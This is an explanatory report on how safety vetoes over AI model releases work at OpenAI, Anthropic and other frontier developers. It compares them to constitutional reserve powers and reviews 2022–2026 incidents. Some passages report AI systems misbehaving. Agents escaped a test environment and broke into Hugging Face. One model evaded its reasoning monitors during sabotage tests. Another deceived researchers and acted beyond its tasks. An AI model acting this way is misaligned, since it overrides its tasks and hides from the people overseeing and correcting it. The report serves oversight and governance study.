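# Do unused safety vetoes at AI companies keep their force?

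## What is a safety veto, and what would it mean for one to keep its force?

A safety veto is a formal right to delay or block the training or release of an AI model on safety grounds. Several companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, have given this right to a board of directors, a committee of the board, a trust or a single officer. The veto holder is the person or body with this right, and the proposer is the one whose decision the holder can stop, usually the chief executive and management team at an AI company.

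As of December 2026, no public record shows a veto holder blocking a model that management was determined to train or release. This may be because management respects the veto holder so much that it never proposes anything the veto holder would refuse, or because the veto holder is so weak that it approves whatever management proposes.

Suppose a company's engineers finish ten models, two of them dangerous. Under a strong committee, management shelves the two and submits the other eight, and the committee approves all eight. Under a weak committee, management submits all ten, and the committee approves all ten. Outsiders rarely know how many models a company has finished, so until one of the dangerous models does harm, they see releases and no refusals in both cases. An empty veto record is about equally likely under either explanation, so it should barely shift anyone's opinion about which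 is true. It is also possible that management is careful and would have shelved the two models even without a committee. In that case, the veto has had no effect so far, and nobody has learned whether it could.

In October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restructured itself and promised two state attorneys general that a safety committee would keep its power to halt releases. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could "just be the words on paper", and nobody yet knew which. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Yet they also warn against treating a count of stops as a score, because the most telling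 number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. Both points are right, and the question is hard because outsiders seldom see the decisions that provide the best evidence that a veto works.

### Boards, parents and public benefit corporations

A company's board consists of the directors who supervise its management and can hire or dismiss the chief executive. Directors usually work part-time and depend on management for much of their information about the company. A board committee is a few directors responsible for one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. OpenAI's safety panel is one such committee. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes the panel becoming an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

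Some AI companies also have a nonprofit parent, an organisation with a charitable purpose and no shareholders that controls the business beneath it, often through the right to choose the business's directors. The business may be a public benefit corporation, which Ebrahim (2026) defines as a business that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, such as society and the environment. As Ebrahim points out, the board decides how to weigh those interests against each other, so being a public benefit corporation does not by itself give anyone a veto.

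OpenAI has all of these parts. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and appoints its directors. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, one level above OpenAI Group, and can hold back the company's models.

### From training to release

A veto can only stop something that has not yet happened, so what it can stop depends on when its holder can use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developing a general-purpose model as a series of stages, from collecting data to monitoring the model after release. Pre-training usually takes the most computing. In this stage, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, code and images until it has acquired general knowledge. The report projects that, by 2027, the computing for this stage alone will cost more than $1 billion for some models. Developers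 then fine-tune the model, using selected feedback and specialised data to make it better at the tasks they intend it for.

Testing comes next, although much of it overlaps with training. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many companies compare the results with a safety framework, published rules that link measured capabilities to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

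The company then reviews the test results internally and makes a decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. The last stage is release, when customers get access to the model through the company's servers or, in the case of an open-weight model, download the numerical values that make it work. After release, the company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, so a veto on an open-weight model must come before release to have any effect.

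A veto could be used at any of these points, and each has a drawback. Before pre-training, a refusal wastes little money, but the veto holder has no test results and must argue from forecasts. A decision made then would also miss abilities that appear later. This problem is growing, since the 2026 safety report finds that improvements have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Just before release, the veto holder has the most evidence, but a refusal leaves a very expensive model unused while competitors sell theirs. The same report also finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world, and that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a veto holder who waits for proof of danger may wait too long.

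Some safety frameworks have separate rules for restricting deployment and pausing development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these frameworks, quotes the rules of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and it must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. The second rule makes sense because thieves can steal a model the company has never released.

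Much can go wrong before anyone proposes a release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and policy advocates who track OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general (Calvin is one of them), counts more than 17,000 actions in a single weekend's attack. A right to block releases could not have prevented any of this, because no release was pending. The decisions that mattered came earlier, about how to test the models and whether to carry on after the first warnings. More generally, Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which have by then made it hard to avoid.

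Companies also stop their own work, which is easy to confuse with a veto. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of a model named Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Later that month, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a pause in training. At the end of September the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its own researchers raised; its head of safety systems told the Associated Press, in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". These cases show that a frontier company can stop during development or before release, but not that anyone can make it stop. Management may have acted on its own judgement or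 because it expected the safety committee to object, and the veto would deserve credit only in the second case.

### Legal force and practical force

A veto has legal force if the documents or the law still give its holder the right to use it, and practical force if that right changes what the proposer does. Vetoes often have one kind of force without the other.

Something can have legal force without practical force, or the reverse. A speed limit on a country road that the police never watch is legally valid, but everybody drives at the speed they like. A grandmother who owns no share of the family house has no legal power to stop its sale, but her dismay at the idea is enough to keep it off the market.

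Anyone with the documents can check a veto's legal force by reading them, though at AI companies some of the important documents are secret. Practical force is harder to check, because that requires comparing what management does with what it would have done if nobody held the veto. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). That standard is sensible for a company but hard to apply to a veto, whose best results may be proposals that management quietly dropped.

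A veto's practical force can also vary with the proposal. A committee might have no influence over the tone of a chatbot but a great deal over a model that could help someone build a weapon. The absence of vetoes on ordinary releases is therefore weak evidence of how much influence the committee would have over an extreme one.

### The vocabulary of unused powers

Most of the useful terms for discussing unused powers come from constitutional law. A *reserve power* is one that a head of state may use without ministers' advice or against it, and normally keeps for emergencies. A *constitutional convention* is an unwritten rule that officials treat as binding although courts do not enforce it. A convention can limit how someone uses a legal right. In Britain, for example, a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but by convention the monarch gives it, and the last refusal was Queen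 Anne's in 1708.

*Disuse* means that nobody has used a power for a long time. *Desuetude* means that a power has lost its validity or accepted legitimacy through long disuse that those concerned have come to treat as settled. The difference is important for AI companies. A fire extinguisher that has hung on a wall for twenty years is in disuse, but nobody concludes that it would be improper to use it. A power falls into desuetude only if people stop regarding its use as a legitimate option, and the passage of time alone doesn't cause that.

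*Anticipated reaction* occurs when a proposer changes course because it expects a veto. This is how an unused power could still have practical force.

A *suspensive veto* can delay a decision for a fixed time but cannot block it permanently. The British House of Lords has one over most bills, which the elected House of Commons can pass without its consent after roughly a year. Kolter has said that OpenAI's committee can request delays "until certain mitigations are met". Such a delay has no time limit, so it could last a week or for ever, depending on what the committee asks for and who decides whether the company has done it.

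A *failed veto* is an attempted veto that others overrule, bypass or reverse, or that leads to the holder losing its office or power. When Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg announced in 2008 that he would not approve a euthanasia law, parliament changed the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval. A failed veto gives the proposer some evidence about who would win a dispute, which an unused veto does not.

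### Why compare companies with constitutions?

The safety vetoes at AI companies are only a few years old, and nobody knows yet what will happen to them. Constitutional history provides about three centuries of cases with known outcomes, in which holders left their vetoes unused, revived them or lost them, and others defied or abolished them.

The history of one Canadian power, disallowance, includes several of these. Disallowance let the federal government strike down a provincial law after the lieutenant-governor, the Crown's representative in the province, had approved it. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019) recounts that early federal governments used the power extensively, but it became rare after 1911 and came back briefly after Alberta elected the radical Social Credit party in 1935. It was last used in 1943, against an Alberta law that banned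 land sales to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a Christian community that farms in common. A related power, reservation, let a lieutenant-governor send a bill to the federal government instead of approving it, and one in Saskatchewan did so in 1961, to general surprise. A failed constitutional package of 1971 would have abolished both powers, and the constitutional changes of 1982 left them in place.

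So disallowance has kept its legal force for more than eighty years without being used. The Centre thinks further use of either power is extremely unlikely, except that a government might still use one to stop a province from seceding illegally. Provincial ministers can therefore ignore disallowance when they draft ordinary bills, such as one on school buses, but it may still matter to a premier planning an illegal secession.

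The comparison has limits. Much of the pressure against royal and federal vetoes arose because elected legislatures had passed the laws, and a chief executive who wants to release a product has no such public mandate. A power over legislation may also go decades without a serious occasion for its use, while a frontier company may release several models in a year. It therefore makes more sense to count occasions than years, since five years without a veto at such a company could include more missed or declined opportunities than a generation without one in a monarchy.

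The largest difference between a monarch's veto and a safety veto is secrecy. The whole country hears when a monarch refuses a bill, but a board committee can refuse a model in private, and the public may learn only that a product came out in June instead of April. Calling a safety veto "never exercised" therefore means only that no use of it is publicly known. For example, in November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. On 12 May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public still does not know when or why the committee made those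 two requests.

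## Who at AI companies can delay or block a model?

A company can write a safety veto as an approval rule or as an objection rule. Under an approval rule, a release waits until the veto holder says yes. Under an objection rule, it goes ahead unless the holder says no. A committee that is busy, badly informed or afraid of a quarrel tends to do nothing, which stops a release only under an approval rule. The outcome when the holder stays silent therefore matters about as much as the right itself. It also matters who can overrule the holder, and who appoints and removes its members.

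OpenAI and Anthropic have the most elaborate arrangements for delaying or blocking a model. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release. Anthropic leaves nearly all such decisions to two executives, but a trust can choose most of the directors who oversee them.

### How OpenAI's committee got its veto

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) started without a veto. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as a group that would make recommendations to the full board. Four directors led it: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Six of the first nine members were therefore Altman and people who worked for him. The committee's first task was to spend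 90 days reviewing processes that several of its members ran.

In September 2024, the committee recommended making itself independent, and the board agreed. Altman and the employees left. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, as the other members. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". "Along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board could each delay a release, or that the committee needed the board's agreement and so had no veto of its own.

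The October 2025 agreements resolved most of this ambiguity. To restructure, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California, where it is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that the committee "has and will continue to have the authority to require mitigation measures". These measures can go as far as "halting the release of models or AI systems", and the committee can require them even if a model's measured risks are within the company's limits for release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the power in almost the same words.

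Neither text requires the full board to agree to a halt. Under the clause about thresholds, the committee can stop a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework, so management can't argue that passing those tests rules out a halt.

A few days after the agreements, Kolter described the power more mildly, telling O'Brien that the committee could "do things like request delays of model releases". A request, unlike a requirement, can be refused. Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and he again used the verb "request" in his court testimony about the two delays the committee had sought. He may have been using a polite word for an order, or he may have meant that the committee asks and management decides. The California text is the better guide to the committee's formal powers, but Kolter's wording is a better guide to how it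 works in practice.

### What happens if OpenAI's committee says nothing?

OpenAI's public documents point to different answers. Under the California memorandum, a contract between the OpenAI Foundation and the company beneath it is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with existing practice. That sounds like an approval rule, under which a release would wait for the committee's approval.

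The *Preparedness Framework* reads more like an objection rule. It leaves the final decision to release a model to OpenAI's chief executive or a designee. The committee "can review decisions", and the board may reverse them, but the release goes ahead if neither acts.

Kolter's testimony fits the approval rule somewhat better. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee's requests for more data came "prior to final review". Kolter said such requests held up a launch, which would be unlikely unless the launch was waiting for that review.

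The contract would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain points out that the company has not disclosed whether the approval right is still in place, or how it interprets "safety and security". The memorandum's clause on halting covers only releases, so the committee could stop a training run or a dangerous test only under the approval right. If the contract defines safety and security broadly, the committee might have had a say in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but a narrow definition may prevent it from acting until a model is finished.

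The *Preparedness Framework* dates from before the restructuring and describes the SSC as a committee of a single OpenAI board. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this at the time. Such a rule would create a point for a veto during training, provided that someone outside management had to accept the documentation.

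### Who can overrule OpenAI's committee?

The Foundation's board is the most obvious body that could change the committee's authority. It set out that authority in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, and a board that creates a committee by resolution can normally change it with another resolution. The California Attorney General must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum gives the state no right to refuse the change.

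OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has legal backing that a company policy lacks, through a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Neither party can end the memorandum alone, and a court in San Francisco hears any dispute about it. If OpenAI ignored the committee's order to halt a release, California could sue, and management would have to defend itself to a judge as well as its own directors.

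OpenAI's two boards have almost the same members. When Not For Private Gain reviewed them for its September 2026 report, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman, the chief executive, sits on both. If the committee stopped a release and the Foundation's board met to discuss limiting the committee's power, he would have a vote, and most of the other directors would also be directors of the company that wanted the release. Largely the same directors also oversee both parties to the approval contract. They would have to send California any material amendment, but they would not need to persuade an opposing board to agree to it.

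The agreements address this problem by limiting what directors may consider. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. This rule would give a director who wants to support the committee a legal reason to do so. It would be less useful against a director who believes, or claims to believe, that a quick release serves the mission.

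The Foundation's board also appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the company's directors can replace the chief executive. An earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. A committee that management defied could in principle ask the Foundation to change the company's leadership, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would have to act against themselves.

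### Paul Christiano and the committee's independence

The memorandum requires that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet the requirement. If nobody has left, the SSC now has five members, three of whom are also directors of the company whose models the committee can stop.

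Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI systems with human interests. He has also advised the US government on testing frontier models, a role in which he recuses himself from all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI. On joining the board, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that he was encouraged by how seriously his colleagues took these issues. Few companies give someone with such concerns a seat on the committee that can stop their products, though Christiano is only one of its members.

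The committee depends mostly on its chair and on management for information. Its chair, Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as the board, but this does not help if management has told the board nothing. The *Preparedness Framework* partly fills this gap by allowing the committee to demand reports directly from management.

Hardly anyone outside the company learns what the SSC decides. Senior company staff meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee are available to it twice a year. But the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the state or the public that the SSC has halted a model.

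### OpenAI's internal advisers

Decisions pass through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal company body, before they reach the SSC. The group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or advise that the safeguards are too weak. If staff disagree about whether the *Preparedness Framework* covers a model, the group makes the final decision.

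The advisory group cannot delay or block a model. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may accept any remaining risks after hearing its advice. Management may go ahead even if the group advises against a release. It can also decide without waiting for the group, which under the framework does not have the ability to "filibuster". Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, so ignoring it might embarrass management.

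The group's role also has little legal support. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for violating the newer framework, but Not For Private Gain found that this framework omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

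### Anthropic's two executives

Anthropic has no equivalent of the SSC. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards around them and the reasons for going ahead. The report goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or release that depends on it, then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

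The officer's duties under Anthropic's policy include approving decisions to develop or release models, which looks like a veto inside management. But the policy has no procedure for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule about who appoints or removes the officer. Unless some other document protects the post, an officer who refused to approve a model might lose the job. The post has also been held by insiders. According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took it over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024.

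Anthropic's policy has one rule that requires real approval from people outside management. It concerns marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's own models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can withhold approval by refusing or staying silent. This is the closest thing to a safety veto in the policy. The decision it covers should worry people, since a company needs the argument most when it cannot show that its models are safe.

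The rule has weak points in its trigger and its timing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes the extra approval as applying when a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but the July 2026 text requires it only when marginal risk plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means, so an executive whose decision the board and trust might block may also decide whether they get to vote. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a model released between reports could reach customers before the board or the trust has approved anything.

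The policy also commits Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, but cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The policy does not name anyone outside management who could enforce these commitments.

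### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's main power is to choose Anthropic's directors. Apart from the marginal-risk rule, it has no direct say over the company's models, though it is often mistaken for a body that can veto them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold Class T shares, a special class that lets them elect a growing number of directors. They now elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that they can also remove the directors they elect, and that the arrangement is meant to keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

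If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could tell management, since Anthropic describes advising the board and leadership as part of their role. If management disagreed, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, and the new majority would then have to order the chief executive to stop the release or appoint another chief executive. The trust's power is therefore better suited to changing the company's direction over a year than to stopping an imminent release, especially as the trustees may learn of the decision only after the executives have made it.

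The trust has had better information since April 2026. Anthropic must now brief the trustees regularly, and they can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. A critical review could embarrass management or alarm the board, but it does not delay a release. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the policy does not yet require them to finish before the board and trust see the report.

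Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may make its founders more important. As it got ready for the sale, the company prepared to give Amodei and the other founders supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. These could protect the founders from outside shareholders, who would then find it harder to press the company to release a model or hold one back.

Supervoting shares would not change who holds the Class T shares, so the trust could still elect a majority of the seven directors. But if those directors clashed with Amodei, they would face a chief executive with extra votes on other matters. The trust's power can also be amended. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent.

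### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The other large developers keep these decisions inside management. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a critical capability level can't be generally released until a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named several such bodies, including the AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led. The framework does not prevent Google's top executives from overruling these bodies.

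Meta's February 2025 framework commits the company to stop developing a model if it cannot reduce the model's critical risks, but senior decision-makers at Meta judge whether that is the case. Under the framework Microsoft published the same month, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on whether to deploy a model. Staff can advise these people, but neither framework gives anyone a veto over their decisions. The companies' boards keep their ordinary power to dismiss executives.

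Microsoft also had a formal say over OpenAI's models. The two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both, to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. It is unclear whether the board still operates. The decision-making rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* give it no role, and the California memorandum does not mention it. The companies' contracts may still require its approval, but nothing in OpenAI's published rules suggests that a release in 2026 would need it.

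| Holder | Trigger | Power | If the holder stays silent | Who can overrule it | Who appoints and removes members | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Its own safety or security concerns; no threshold needed | Delays or halts a release | Unclear: the promised approval right implies waiting, the *Preparedness Framework* implies release | Foundation board, by changing the committee's authority after notice to California | Foundation board | Management; no duty to tell the state or public |
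| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | A model may reach a capability threshold | Recommends | Management can proceed | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Management; employees may request a summary |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | A Risk Report or a related model decision | Approves or refuses | No published rule | No published procedure for a disagreement | No published rule | Board and trust, afterwards |
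| Anthropic: board and trust together | Marginal risk plays a major role | Each must approve the Risk Report | Approval is missing | Nobody under the current policy, though the board can change the policy | Trust elects most directors; trustees choose their successors | Management |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust alone | None needed | Elects and removes directors; cannot block a release | Management's decision stands | Stockholders, by amending the trust's powers | Trustees | Public learns of new directors |
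| Google DeepMind: internal councils | A critical capability level | Approve the safety case | Release waits | Top management | Company | No general duty to publish decisions |
| Meta: senior decision-makers | High or critical risk | Decide for management | No separate veto | Chief executive | Company | No general duty to publish decisions |
| Microsoft: executive officers or delegates | A high-risk capability | Decide for management | Release waits | Chief executive | Company | No general duty to publish decisions |

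## Has any of these vetoes been used, bypassed or rewritten?

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had ever halted a release. He later testified that the committee had requested two delays, for models he did not name. He said management did not resist, so the requests are poor evidence of what would happen if management did resist.

One of the two may have concerned an open-weight model that OpenAI planned to release in July 2025. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that Altman postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests. The timing was awkward because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled a rival open model with a trillion parameters hours earlier. OpenAI released its model in August. Altman announced the delay himself and did not mention the committee,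 but he might have done the same if the committee had asked for the delay.

### The GPT-4 test in India

The clearest known bypass of a safety approval took place in 2022, two years before OpenAI set up the committee. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. He said that after the board found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

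Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the Times published the story, he corrected himself, saying that Bing had included results from an early version of GPT-4 in some small tests. The safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

Both sides now agree that members of the public used the model before the safety board had cleared it, but they differ on how much this matters. Microsoft describes it as a small experiment, while Kokotajlo told Roose that OpenAI's safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down. The later approval is at least as troubling as the test, because a company that can skip a review and get approval afterwards has little reason to wait next time.

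### What OpenAI's directors heard about approvals

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out which approvals the company had obtained. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

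According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also did not mention the test in India during a six-hour board meeting. The directors learned about it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had excused a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

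Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, responded to Toner by citing an outside law firm's review, which had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. Taylor's response did not address whether the directors had received wrong information about approvals, which could have happened even if they dismissed Altman for other reasons.

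The error may have been innocent, since the joint review was new and busy executives could easily have lost track of what had gone through it. But its effect would have been the same whether or not it was deliberate, because directors cannot object to a release they believe someone else has already approved.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI tightened its controls in June 2026 as its models approached the highest risk level for biology in its *Preparedness Framework*. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, The Next Web treats this as a precedent for the framework having a real effect, but doubts that the framework would withstand commercial pressure.

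OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A committee of part-time directors cannot make decisions like that one, and in practice the staff on duty are the first people able to stop a dangerous test.

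The committee's known role began afterwards. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the committee on strict new controls and their impact, and that the committee was overseeing a review of the incident. A week later, it said it would go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not say that the committee had ordered any of the controls.

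Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which made the pause public on 18 August, acknowledges that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

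Fortune reported that the pause was OpenAI's first over safety. The company had partly committed to it in advance, because the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to pause development of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had worked out further safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Management was therefore both following a published rule and reacting to an embarrassing incident, and either could have caused a pause without pressure from the committee.

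OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. By then it had put new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. As far as outsiders can tell, the company stopped the run, wrote the conditions for restarting it and judged that it had met them. OpenAI has not said whether the committee checked that judgment.

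One of the new rules would have changed the decision in June. If OpenAI's monitoring system now detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the staff on duty had to decide that a pause was necessary. The new rule may do more to prevent accidents during training than any power the committee has over releases. But management made the rule for its own employees and can change it.

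### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating. Two days later, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get access "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers initially got the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

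OpenAI had test results that supported its position. It found that when attackers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another OpenAI test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

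Other results were worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Given all the evidence, a careful committee could have approved the release or asked for another month of work.

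This was therefore the most important occasion yet for the committee to use its power, and the public does not know what it did. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its statements explaining the August pause, the Critical rating and the release. In September 2024, though, it had announced that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. The committee may well have reviewed Astra too, and may even have caused some of the summer's delays. But no primary source shows that it voted on the model, and the *Preparedness Framework* gave the release decision to the chief executive or a designee. Christiano could not have voted on the release, because he announced that he was joining the committee six days after it.

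### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second training pause

In its next decision, by contrast, OpenAI withheld a model. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, with major improvements in handling tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

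This is the best public example of a frontier company giving up a product for safety reasons. OpenAI's head of safety systems, an employee, explained the decision to the press, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described it as the company's own choice. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier and may have influenced the decision, but the test results would have given management enough reason to stop without him.

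OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by withholding the model. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Customers could buy these in the meantime, and by November they could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Withholding a model would be much harder for a company that had nothing else to sell and was losing customers to a rival.

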